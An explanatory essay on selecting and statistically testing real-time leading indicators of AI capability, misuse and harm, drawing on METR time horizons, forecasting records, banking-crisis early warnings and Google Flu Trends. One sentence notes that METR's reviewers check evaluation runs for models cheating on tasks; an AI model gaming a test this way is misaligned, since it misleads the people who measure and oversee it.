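# Choosing real-time leading indicators for AI capability and risk trends

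## What a leading indicator is and what it would track in AI

Managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) requires knowing what the most capable systems can do, how fast that is changing, how many people use them to do harm, and how much harm follows. Direct evidence on these questions tends to arrive late. Economists have long had a similar problem with recessions, which official figures confirm only some months after they begin. They responded by looking for leading indicators, which are statistics that move, or at least become available, before the thing they are used to predict. AI researchers have begun to ask for similar indicators.

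Capability test results can arrive weeks after a model's release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR skips some models for lack of capacity. The wait between release and result was 15 days for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 77 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, based on METR's update log and the release dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. METR posted the last two results a day apart, so people who followed the series waited weeks for news of either model and then got both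 results almost together.

Reports that summarise the evidence are slower still. The first International AI Safety Report, a broad expert survey of the field, came out in January 2025. Two interim updates followed that autumn because, as Sarma and colleagues note, capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual cycle.

Companies also decide how much of the evidence outsiders see. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which had given it a high level of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though it left them free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers.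 That reason is understandable, but the redactions leave outside readers with relatively little evidence for checking the conclusions.

### Targets, proxies and nowcasts

A target quantity is the slow or hidden thing that one wants to know, and a proxy is a measurable series used in its place. In many countries, for example, a builder must obtain a permit before starting a home, so the number of new permits tends to rise and fall some time before home construction does. That makes permits a leading indicator of construction. Hours worked on building sites rise and fall with construction and are a coincident indicator. Sales of kitchen furniture for new homes come afterwards and are a lagging indicator. The time between a signal and the event it signals is the lead time. Permits are an imperfect proxy, since a builder can obtain one and then let it lapse when interest rates go up.

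Publication lag, the time between a change in the world and its appearance in published data, can cancel an indicator's lead. If permits run two months ahead of construction but the permit office publishes three months late, the permit data give no warning. A coincident series can be very useful if it is published quickly. Suppose that official construction figures take six weeks to appear and that cement suppliers report their deliveries the next day. Deliveries do not move before construction does, but an analyst can use them to estimate the current level of construction. Such an estimate of the target's present value, made before official or direct measurements arrive, is called a nowcast.

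A leading indicator, in the sense that matters for AI, is therefore a proxy whose movements become known before the matching movement in the target, or before anyone can measure that movement. Two small formulas keep these cases apart. Let *L* be the time by which the proxy moves ahead of the target in the world, and let *P* stand for a publication lag:

- notice before the event = *L* − *P*(proxy)
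- advance over the direct measurement = *L* − *P*(proxy) + *P*(target)

Gemini 3 Pro's test results appeared 77 days after its release. A hypothetical proxy that jumped on release day and became public a week later would have an *L* of zero, because it would give no advance notice of the event, but it would still be available 70 days before the direct measurement. Much of what people hope for from real-time indicators of AI is probably this faster reporting of events that have already happened.

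### Four different targets

"AI risk" is too loose a target for any proxy. At least four quantities hide inside it.

A dangerous capability is a system's ability to do something harmful, such as break into computer networks or design a pathogen, either at someone's direction or on its own. The capability exists whether or not anyone has used it. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond once a system has such a capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before it goes on sale.

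The growth rate of that capability is a separate target, because the rate can change too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that progress on several capability metrics clearly accelerated around the 2024 arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It adds that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

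Misuse prevalence is the share of users, accounts or conversations that involve a given kind of misuse. It can fall even as the total amount of misuse grows. For example, if the number of users triples while prevalence halves, the number of misusers rises by half.

Realised harm is the damage people suffer, such as lost money, system outages and injuries. It depends on defences as well as attackers, so it can fall while misuse rises. It can also stay low for a long time while dangerous capability grows, if developers keep their strongest models to themselves or nobody has yet tried the worst things those models can do.

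A proxy can track one of these targets well and mislead on another, as METR's time horizon shows. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that the series is a decent guide to the growth rate but a poor one to the level. The estimated growth rate still depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

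The same series can be even more misleading when readers apply it to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that analysts infer from benchmark scores with figures from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because this is one commentator's comparison of quite different data sets. Still, a gap of that size would matter a great deal to somebody estimating how much real research AI can take over, and much less to somebody checking only whether capability is growing faster this year than last.

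Proxies for harm have the opposite limitation. A count of AI-assisted frauds might track one kind of actual harm fairly well, but it would provide almost no information about the most capable systems, because fraudsters can succeed with old, cheap models.

### What delay costs

A delay matters more when the target moves faster. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, data that are *d* months old understate its present value by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). For a capability that doubled every 3.6 months, six-month-old data would understate the present value by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. METR estimated that its time horizon has doubled somewhat more slowly since 2023, every 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

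| Age of the data | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Relying on an old measurement leaves less time to act. Suppose a regulator has decided on a level of capability that would call for new safeguards, and the latest measurement, now six months old, put the best model at a quarter of that level. The model would need two doublings to reach it, which at 3.6 months each would take 7.2 months from the date of the measurement. Six of those months have already passed, so the regulator has about five weeks left.

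Developers must make the same calculation when they decide how often to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper that scores companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a test every six months, the developer would have to set that threshold at less than a third of the dangerous level. With monthly tests, it could set the threshold at about four-fifths of that level.

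All this assumes steady exponential growth, which may not hold. The factor also describes only the quantity that was measured, and a model with three times the time horizon is not obviously three times as dangerous. Some dangerous abilities may appear suddenly once a model can perform every step of a task, and an average growth rate is not much help in anticipating those.

### Why a series might lead

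One series can move before another by coincidence, so we need a reason to expect a candidate indicator to lead. Five reasons come up repeatedly, and each can fail in a different way.

In the most straightforward case, the proxy measures an input. Developers need chips before they can train a model, much as builders need cement. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the more robust signals of where AI is heading, but warn that computing power is necessary for capability, not sufficient. This kind of proxy becomes unreliable when the rate at which inputs turn into capability changes. For example, a better training method can raise capability with the same number of chips. A company may also buy more chips only to serve its existing customers, which adds no new capability.

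Other proxies track a milestone that has to come before the feared ability. A system that loses track of a plan after an hour cannot run a week-long cyberattack unaided, so progress at keeping to a plan would be worth watching. Such a proxy fails if the milestone can be bypassed, for example if human attackers do the planning and leave only the technical steps to the model. It also fails if the feared ability follows the milestone too quickly for anyone to respond.

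A proxy can lead the target without contributing to it if the two share a cause. A large investment in an AI company might lead it to advertise sales jobs within weeks and release a stronger model a year later. The investment causes both, although sales staff play no part in training the model. The proxy is reliable only while the shared cause is the main reason it changes. If the company is advertising because a rival hired away its sales team, the advertisements don't indicate that a stronger model is coming.

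Prediction markets, expert surveys and share prices aggregate expectations. They can move before any published measurement because some participants know, or guess, things that have not been published. They become unreliable when participants share a blind spot or rely on the same late data. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By 5 March, after a new model came in at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was already much too conservative. Groups have erred in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2021–2023 forecasting experiment in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Expectations can also change the outcome, since optimistic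 forecasts attract money that speeds up development.

Finally, a proxy may detect early cases of the target. A handful of reports about a new kind of AI-enabled fraud may come before a wave of it. The harm has already begun by then, but the reports still arrive before the full count is available and before the wave. This works only if the harm starts small and the early cases resemble the later ones. A single catastrophic attack might have no smaller precursors. And if investigators start looking harder, they will find "early cases" of something that has been going on for years.

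A plausible explanation of why one series would lead another justifies testing for a lead, but past data on both series must show whether the lead exists.

### Canaries

Researchers have worked out the search for milestones more explicitly than any other approach. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) set out a method for finding early warning signs of large changes in AI. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. The method starts from a particular event of concern and has three steps.

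Experts begin by naming milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers what limits the methods they use every day, and turning each limitation into a milestone. They advise against asking these researchers outright for the steps to human-level AI, because that question lies outside their expertise. The experts then draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. From the finished map they pick out the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that block the only way to something important.

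*Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, reports a partial trial from 2020. The event was "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts, in fields ranging from machine learning to animal cognition, about the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. They drew 34 milestones from the answers.

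One canary on the resulting map was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can later retrieve and update. Flexible memory needs compact representations, since a system cannot store everything in full detail. A system with flexible memory can more easily reinterpret old data in light of new information and keep learning as fresh data arrive. It can also cope better when a reward comes long after the action that earned it, because it remembers what it did. A marked advance in memory would therefore be a reason to expect advances in all of these abilities.

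The method's obvious weakness is that its results depend on the map. In the trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without the experts, and they acknowledge that it is one of many possible mappings. They also cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. The choice of canaries is therefore unstable. Cremer and Whittlestone named two in the 2020 paper and three in the 2021 version, which also draws on interviews with 25 experts.

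Events since then give some further reason for doubt. The other canary of 2020 was "symbol-like representations", which on the map underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatical prose and do difficult mathematics, but it is hard to say when symbol-like representations arrived. They may have arrived unnoticed, or the map's arrow from them to those abilities may have been wrong, but in either case a canary gives no warning if no one can observe it.

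Cremer and Whittlestone answer some of these objections fairly. They argue that researchers and officials already use mental maps to choose what to work on or worry about, and that a map debated by a varied group should be wrong less often. They would also rather watch some canaries that turn out to be false alarms than miss an important change. Neither point helps if the event follows the canary immediately, and they concede that their method assumes a lag between the two.

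### The gap, and what would fill it

In a review RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote, "We lack real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains." They argue that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if AI transforms the economy or security in the late 2020s. They would like monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, with many high-frequency signals feeding several statistical models and human analysts adjusting the results.

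The review rates three signals as highly robust: computing power, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts, so a high rating is not evidence that a signal changes ahead of the trend it is meant to predict. The review considers the extent to which AI speeds up AI research the indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and companies hold most of the data on it. METR tried to assess this at Anthropic seven months after the review, with the redactions already described.

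Sarma and colleagues synthesise published work and report no new measurements. Language models drafted most of their text, which the human authors then checked and revised. The diagnosis is therefore best read as an informed judgement on the literature. It is consistent with *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the policy that contained the early warning evaluations. That paper gave the developer only half marks for tracking risk and recommended monitoring indicators other than capability.

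To fill the gap, an indicator would need a short publication lag and enough lead time for someone to act. The lead time needed depends on the response. A company might tighten a model's filters within days, while a legislature may need a year or more, so the same series can be useful to the company but come too late for the legislature.

An indicator's meaning should also stay stable, so that a given reading indicates the same thing next year as it does now. This is hard to achieve when the system being measured changes quickly. By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, so METR marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

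Coverage means the series includes the systems, people and activities that matter for the target. METR's public series leaves out unreleased models, and its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. A series that covers only checkable tasks may therefore overstate how well models do other work.

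Indicators that are expensive to measure can't be updated as often. METR does about a thousand runs for each model, and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating. A program that counts web pages can run every hour for almost nothing, but its count may change whenever a website changes its layout.

The last property is resistance to manipulation. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people act on it or are judged by it. In AI, the companies being tracked often produce the data themselves. For example, a developer that knows regulators are counting its job advertisements can recruit privately instead.

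## How to test whether an indicator leads

A candidate indicator may be cheap and quick to collect and hard to manipulate, yet carry no information about its target. Several tests can show whether it carries any, and the first needs no statistics.

### What the series measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. The same question applies to any proxy. Imagine a consumer agency that publishes a monthly count of complaints about scams in which the caller used a cloned voice. That count depends on more than the number of scams:

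complaints = scams × share of victims who realise that software made the voice × share of those victims who complain

If the number of scams stays the same while a television report doubles the second factor and a simpler complaint form raises the third by 50%, the count triples. Anyone who reads the count as a measure of harm will wrongly conclude that harm has tripled.

An analyst should list these other influences before looking at any correlations, because each gives the analyst something to check. For example, a jump in the week the agency changed its form is probably due to the change. A second source with different faults is also useful. Banks' records of refunds to fraud victims don't depend on whether the victim recognised a cloned voice, so a rise in both series would point to more fraud. Two complaint websites would be a poor pair because the same news story would raise both counts.

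Nobody observes dangerous capability directly, so in practice a test compares the indicator with some reference measure, such as METR's time horizon. A good result then shows that the indicator leads the time horizon, but not how well the time horizon tracks danger.

### Lags and trends

The simplest statistical test is to correlate the proxy with the target at different lags. The analyst compares each month's change in the proxy with the target's change in the same month, then with its change one month later, two months later and so on. If the correlation is highest at three months, the proxy seems to lead by about three months. The analyst then has to subtract the proxy's publication lag from that figure.

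Testing many indicators at many lags makes it easy to find a lead by chance. An analyst who tests 20 unrelated series at six lags each runs 120 tests, and about six of them will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A more serious problem is that most series about AI have been rising, and two rising series correlate even if they are unrelated. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how badly this can mislead. They applied a standard test for a relationship to 100 pairs of unrelated "random walks", series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. The test should have given a false positive for about 5% of the pairs, but it did so for about three-quarters of them. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the false-positive rate was 96%, and the five series appeared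 to account for 59% of the variation on average.

Unrelated random walks often appear related because each tends to stay high or low for long stretches. Each new value is close to the one before, so 50 values contain much less information than 50 independent observations would. Comparing changes instead of levels removes most of the problem. Granger and Newbold got false positives in between 2% and 10% of runs when they used changes in the same kind of series. They also cite a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money supply and on government and other "autonomous" spending. It explained 99% of the variation in levels but essentially none of the variation in yearly changes.

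A model built only on changes can miss a real long-run connection between two series, so it helps to build models with both levels and changes and interpret the results together. Two series can drift apart for months and still be connected in the long run. A company's stock of chips and its electricity use might behave this way, because chips arrive in large batches and engineers take time to switch them on. Statisticians call such series cointegrated and have tests for this, but the tests work best on long series, which are scarce in AI.

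For quantities that grow exponentially, analysts should compare percentage changes, or equivalently changes in logarithms. Even this fails if growth is too smooth. If chip sales and the time horizon both grew at constant rates, their logarithms would be straight lines with a correlation of 1 at every lag, so nobody could tell whether chips led by a month or by two years. Only changes in the growth rate provide information about timing, and AI has had few clear ones. One was the acceleration that Epoch AI found around 2024. An indicator whose growth sped up shortly before then has passed only one test, however many monthly data points lie on either side.

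### Granger's test

In 1969 Clive Granger proposed a more demanding test, which asks whether the proxy improves a forecast that already uses the target's own past. Let *y*(*t*) be the target's growth in month *t* and *x*(*t*) the proxy's growth. With two months of history, the analyst fits two equations:

- without the proxy: *y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *b*₂*y*(*t*−2) + error
- with the proxy: *y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *b*₂*y*(*t*−2) + *c*₁*x*(*t*−1) + *c*₂*x*(*t*−2) + error

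The analyst estimates the coefficients separately for each equation. If the second equation, which includes the proxy's past values, has smaller errors than the first by more than chance would explain, the proxy "Granger-causes" the target. A proxy that only repeats information in the target's own history does not improve the second equation and fails the test.

Despite the test's name, passing it does not show causation. Advertisements for sales jobs could easily pass if the investment that funded the hiring also paid for a stronger model a year later. Similarly, customers who hear rumours of a stronger model may reserve computing capacity, so that the reservations precede the release without causing it. A warning system can use such relationships, but they may break down once the shared cause changes or the rumours stop.

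Failing the test is not conclusive either. Granger and Newbold point out that true lags need not be whole multiples of the interval between observations. A two-week lead can disappear in monthly figures. The second equation also has five coefficients, and a quarterly series that began in early 2023 provides only about 15 observations to estimate them.

### Using only what people knew at the time

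An equation will usually fit the data used to build it, so analysts use out-of-sample testing. For example, an analyst fits the equation to data up to the end of 2024, forecasts the next quarter and records the error, then adds that quarter's data and repeats the process.

A test of whether an indicator leads is fair only if the analyst uses vintages, meaning each series as it stood on the date of the forecast. For example, METR's estimates changed when it enlarged its task suite in 2026, so testing a 2025 forecasting rule on the new figures gives the rule information that nobody had in 2025.

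Calculating a trend can also let in information from the future. A moving average centred on June, for example, includes data from July and August. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018), an article for the Bank for International Settlements, avoids this by calculating each trend from past data alone. Revisions to the data are harder to deal with afterwards, because a web page may show only the latest version. An analyst who hopes to run this kind of test in 2028 should therefore start saving dated copies now.

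### The forecasts to beat

An indicator's forecast errors mean little until one compares them with the errors of a simpler method. Economists often use a forecast of "no change" as the benchmark. For AI, a reasonable equivalent is no change in the growth rate, which means extending the recent trend. The indicator should also improve on what informed people already predict. One can express the gain as a skill score:

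skill = 1 − (error with the indicator ÷ error of the baseline)

A score of zero means the indicator has added nothing, and a negative score means it has made the forecast worse.

Human forecasts of AI progress have recently been an easy baseline to beat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including several that Todd made on the LEAP panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders generally overestimated it slightly.

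| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
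| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

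Todd explains two forecasting errors that matter for choosing a baseline. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. A baseline that extends a trend therefore depends on where the trend starts, and an analyst should choose that starting point before seeing the results. Todd also misjudged the scale. On a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain in percentage points can come shortly before a large one.

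Forecasters have sometimes done better than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench was probably closer to a dangerous capability than the tests forecasters got right, so this miss is a concern for anyone relying on expert opinion for warnings.

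All these results come from a period when AI was advancing quickly, and the questions overlap because the same few models determined most of the answers. Raising every forecast in the table by half would have made most of them more accurate. An indicator that always points upwards could therefore look as good as an informative one. To tell them apart, the test period must include some stretches when progress was slower than people expected.

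### Alarms for rare events

The tests described so far suit a quantity that changes every month. Banking and currency crises are rare, and economists study them with a different method, the signals approach, which Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart developed in the late 1990s. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work* (2000) describes how the analyst sets a threshold for each indicator and treats a crossing as a signal that a crisis may follow within a specified period.

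The method carries over easily to jumps in AI capability. Suppose that such jumps occur in 10% of quarters, and that an indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Over 100 quarters, one would expect:

| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If jumps occur in 10 of 100 periods, an indicator with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate will raise 26 alarms, of which only 8, or about 31%, are right. This surprises many people, because an 80% hit rate sounds like an 80% chance that an alarm is right. The indicator is still informative, since an alarm raises the chance of a jump from 10% to 31% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to under 3%. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining jumps. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would make 64% of alarms right, while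 catching every jump at the original false-alarm rate would raise the figure only to 36%.

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, here 20% ÷ 80%, or 0.25. A lower ratio is better, and an uninformative indicator scores about 1. The chance that an alarm is right depends on both this ratio and how rare the event is. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a ratio of roughly 20% as one false call for every five correct ones, which holds only if quiet periods and pre-crisis periods are equally common. They estimate elsewhere that a crisis follows about half of all alarms.

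Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed events. Analysts show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. The best point on the curve depends on how much harm missed events and false alarms cause. Aldasoro and colleagues lacked reliable estimates of that harm, so they chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises.

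The best-covered indicator was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. A gap of at least 9 percentage points appeared in the three years before 80% of the 30 crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of about 26%. Some false alarms were arguably correct warnings that came too early, since the gap often opens five to seven years before a crisis.

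How far ahead an indicator is tested also affects which one looks best. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2013 paper by Drehmann and Juselius, finds that the credit gap works best at long horizons and the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, at short ones. Testing at a single horizon can mislead. Aldasoro and colleagues found property prices informative about two years before a crisis but useless in the final year, when prices have often already begun to fall. An AI indicator might similarly fall before the event. A company about to start a large training run might stop renting out its spare chips, which would reduce the amount of computing power on the market.

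A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes what Bussière has called an "impossibility theorem", in which governments heed a warning and prevent the crisis, making the prediction wrong. Conversely, a warning can frighten investors into causing the crisis. If a warning persuades an AI developer to delay a model, a simple count will include it as a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore record how people responded to each warning.

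### How little a few events can show

A perfect record may mean very little when it covers few events. If an indicator gave advance warning of both capability jumps in its history, its measured hit rate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100%. The interval extends that low because an indicator with a true hit rate of about 16% would still catch both events about 2.5% of the time (0.158² ≈ 0.025), which is the cutoff for the interval's lower end.

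| Events signalled | Measured hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61–92% |

The last row matches the credit gap's record. These intervals assume that the events are independent, but banking crises often aren't. Of the 19 crises in a smaller sample that Aldasoro and colleagues used to compare their indicators, 12 were part of the global financial crisis.

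Economists pool data from dozens of countries to get as many as 30 crises. Their data include only two for Britain, in 1991 and 2007, so a hit rate measured on Britain alone could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A threshold of 9 caught both British crises, and one above 11.5 missed the second.

AI researchers could get more events to test an indicator against by counting jumps in hacking, biology and mathematics separately. This would add less evidence than the same number of independent events, because one new model can cause jumps in all three at once. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because quiet periods are more common, though neighbouring periods tend to be similar, so each adds less evidence than an independent period would.

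### A stricter standard from medicine

Medical researchers have a related problem, because a trial that waits for patients to die can take many years. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. But a treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts the outcome and still make the outcome worse. In the 1980s doctors knew that certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, and they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died.

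In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that rule out this kind of failure. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The last condition is the demanding one. Once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

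The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs failed because they also harmed patients in ways that the count of irregular beats did not reflect.

An indicator that only triggers an investigation needs to predict, but it doesn't have to meet this standard. The standard matters when someone uses the indicator to judge whether a safeguard has worked. Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot and the number of flagged conversations halves. Misuse may have halved, or users may have learned to phrase requests in ways the filter misses. To check, the company could apply the filter to a random half of its accounts and have investigators examine a sample from both halves for actual misuse. If accounts with equal numbers of flags differ in actual misuse depending on whether they had the filter, the flag count is not a valid surrogate for misuse when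 judging that filter. A count that passes this check could still fail it for another safeguard that works differently.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known attempt to replace a slow official measure with a fast proxy is Google Flu Trends. Its history illustrates most of these tests.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks thousands of healthcare providers each week what share of visits involve flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The results take one to two weeks to arrive. In 2008 Google set out to estimate the same figure from searches, with a delay of about a day. It took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2007, tested how closely each followed the CDC's figures, and combined the best 45 into a model (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

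Google's estimates explained 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures during the period used to build the model, and *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, mentions an initial report of 97% accuracy. But with 50 million candidate queries and fewer than 200 weeks of data, some were bound to match the figures by luck or because they were also popular in winter.

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 flu caused a pandemic. Olson and colleagues calculate that the model registered only 3% of the excess illness in the CDC's data during the first wave. Its national estimates still explained 91% of the weekly variation in that wave, because they rose and fell at the right times, but by only about a thirtieth of the right amount. Correlation alone would therefore have hidden the model's worst failure. Over the whole period of live use, the share of variation it explained fell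 to 64% nationally and from 89% to 3% in New York.

Google rebuilt the model that autumn with data from the pandemic and replaced its historical estimates. The revised series shows 94% of the spring wave. Anyone who tested the revised series without checking when its estimates were made would wrongly conclude that Google had detected the pandemic.

The second failure was an overestimate. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, the model put flu-like illness at 10.6% of visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. It also placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues published the most cited study of these errors, and Google Flu Trends, once presented as a success for big data, came to be used as a warning about it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 without giving a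 reason.

Nobody has established exactly what went wrong. Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that later epidemics differed from earlier ones in season, location and patients' ages. *Social media* mentions other illnesses with similar symptoms, as well as news coverage, which prompts healthy people to search for flu. These are problems of construct validity. The model measured interest in flu, and that interest happened to follow illness closely for several years.

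It's also doubtful that searches ever led infections. If they had, they should have correlated more strongly with laboratory-confirmed flu a week or two later than with flu in the same week. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* found this in only one season, 2003–04. The main benefit of Google Flu Trends was a shorter publication lag, which made it a nowcast.

Google Flu Trends was more useful as a nowcast than its reputation suggests. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that most earlier critics, including Lazer and colleagues, unfairly judged Google's estimates against the CDC's final figures. These critics did not consider that the CDC's first figures, which officials had to use at the time, were also wrong. Kandula and Shaman used archived versions of the CDC data and found that, even without the disastrous 2012–13 season,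 Google's average squared error was still about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures.

Correcting each week's Google flu estimate with a model that used the previous three weeks of search and CDC data cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures and available sooner. The right baseline for such a correction is a forecast from past flu levels alone. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, using search data reduced out-of-sample errors by 16.0% to 52.7% relative to that baseline, depending on how much past data the model used.

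The corrections worked because reliable figures kept arriving a week or two later, so researchers could see when the relationship had changed and adjust for it. Many proxies for AI risk have no reliable figures to be checked against. If nobody measures how common some kind of misuse actually is, a proxy for it can become as inaccurate as Google's model did in 2012–13 without anyone noticing.

### When the feared event has never happened

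Some of the events people most want to predict, such as an AI-designed pandemic, have never occurred, so no one can calculate an indicator's hit rate for them. There are partial substitutes.

When the final outcome doesn't vary, researchers can test an indicator against an intermediate target that does. For example, they could check whether a candidate indicator for AI-assisted biological attacks predicts how much the next model helps novices with laboratory tasks, which they can measure in a controlled trial. The step from laboratory help to an actual attack would still be supported only by argument, and an attacker might take a route that the intermediate target doesn't cover.

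Analysts can also check what the indicator showed before past surprises. The best FrontierMath score had reached 40% by the end of 2025, far above Todd's forecast path, and the Millennium Prize result came about nine months later. Todd had given the scores too little weight, thinking there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. But this is a single success chosen in hindsight. For a fairer test, someone who hasn't seen the indicator should list the surprises, along with periods when people expected a jump that didn't come.

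The most convincing evidence comes from predictions registered in advance. The analyst publishes the indicator, threshold, event and deadline before the data arrive, which removes the temptation to adjust them later. The trend alone must also not be enough to fulfil the prediction. Suppose an analyst writes, "If this index rises by 30% in a quarter, METR's time horizon will at least double within six months." With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow about 2.6-fold in six months anyway, so the prediction would probably come true regardless of the index. Predicting a fourfold increase would be a better test.

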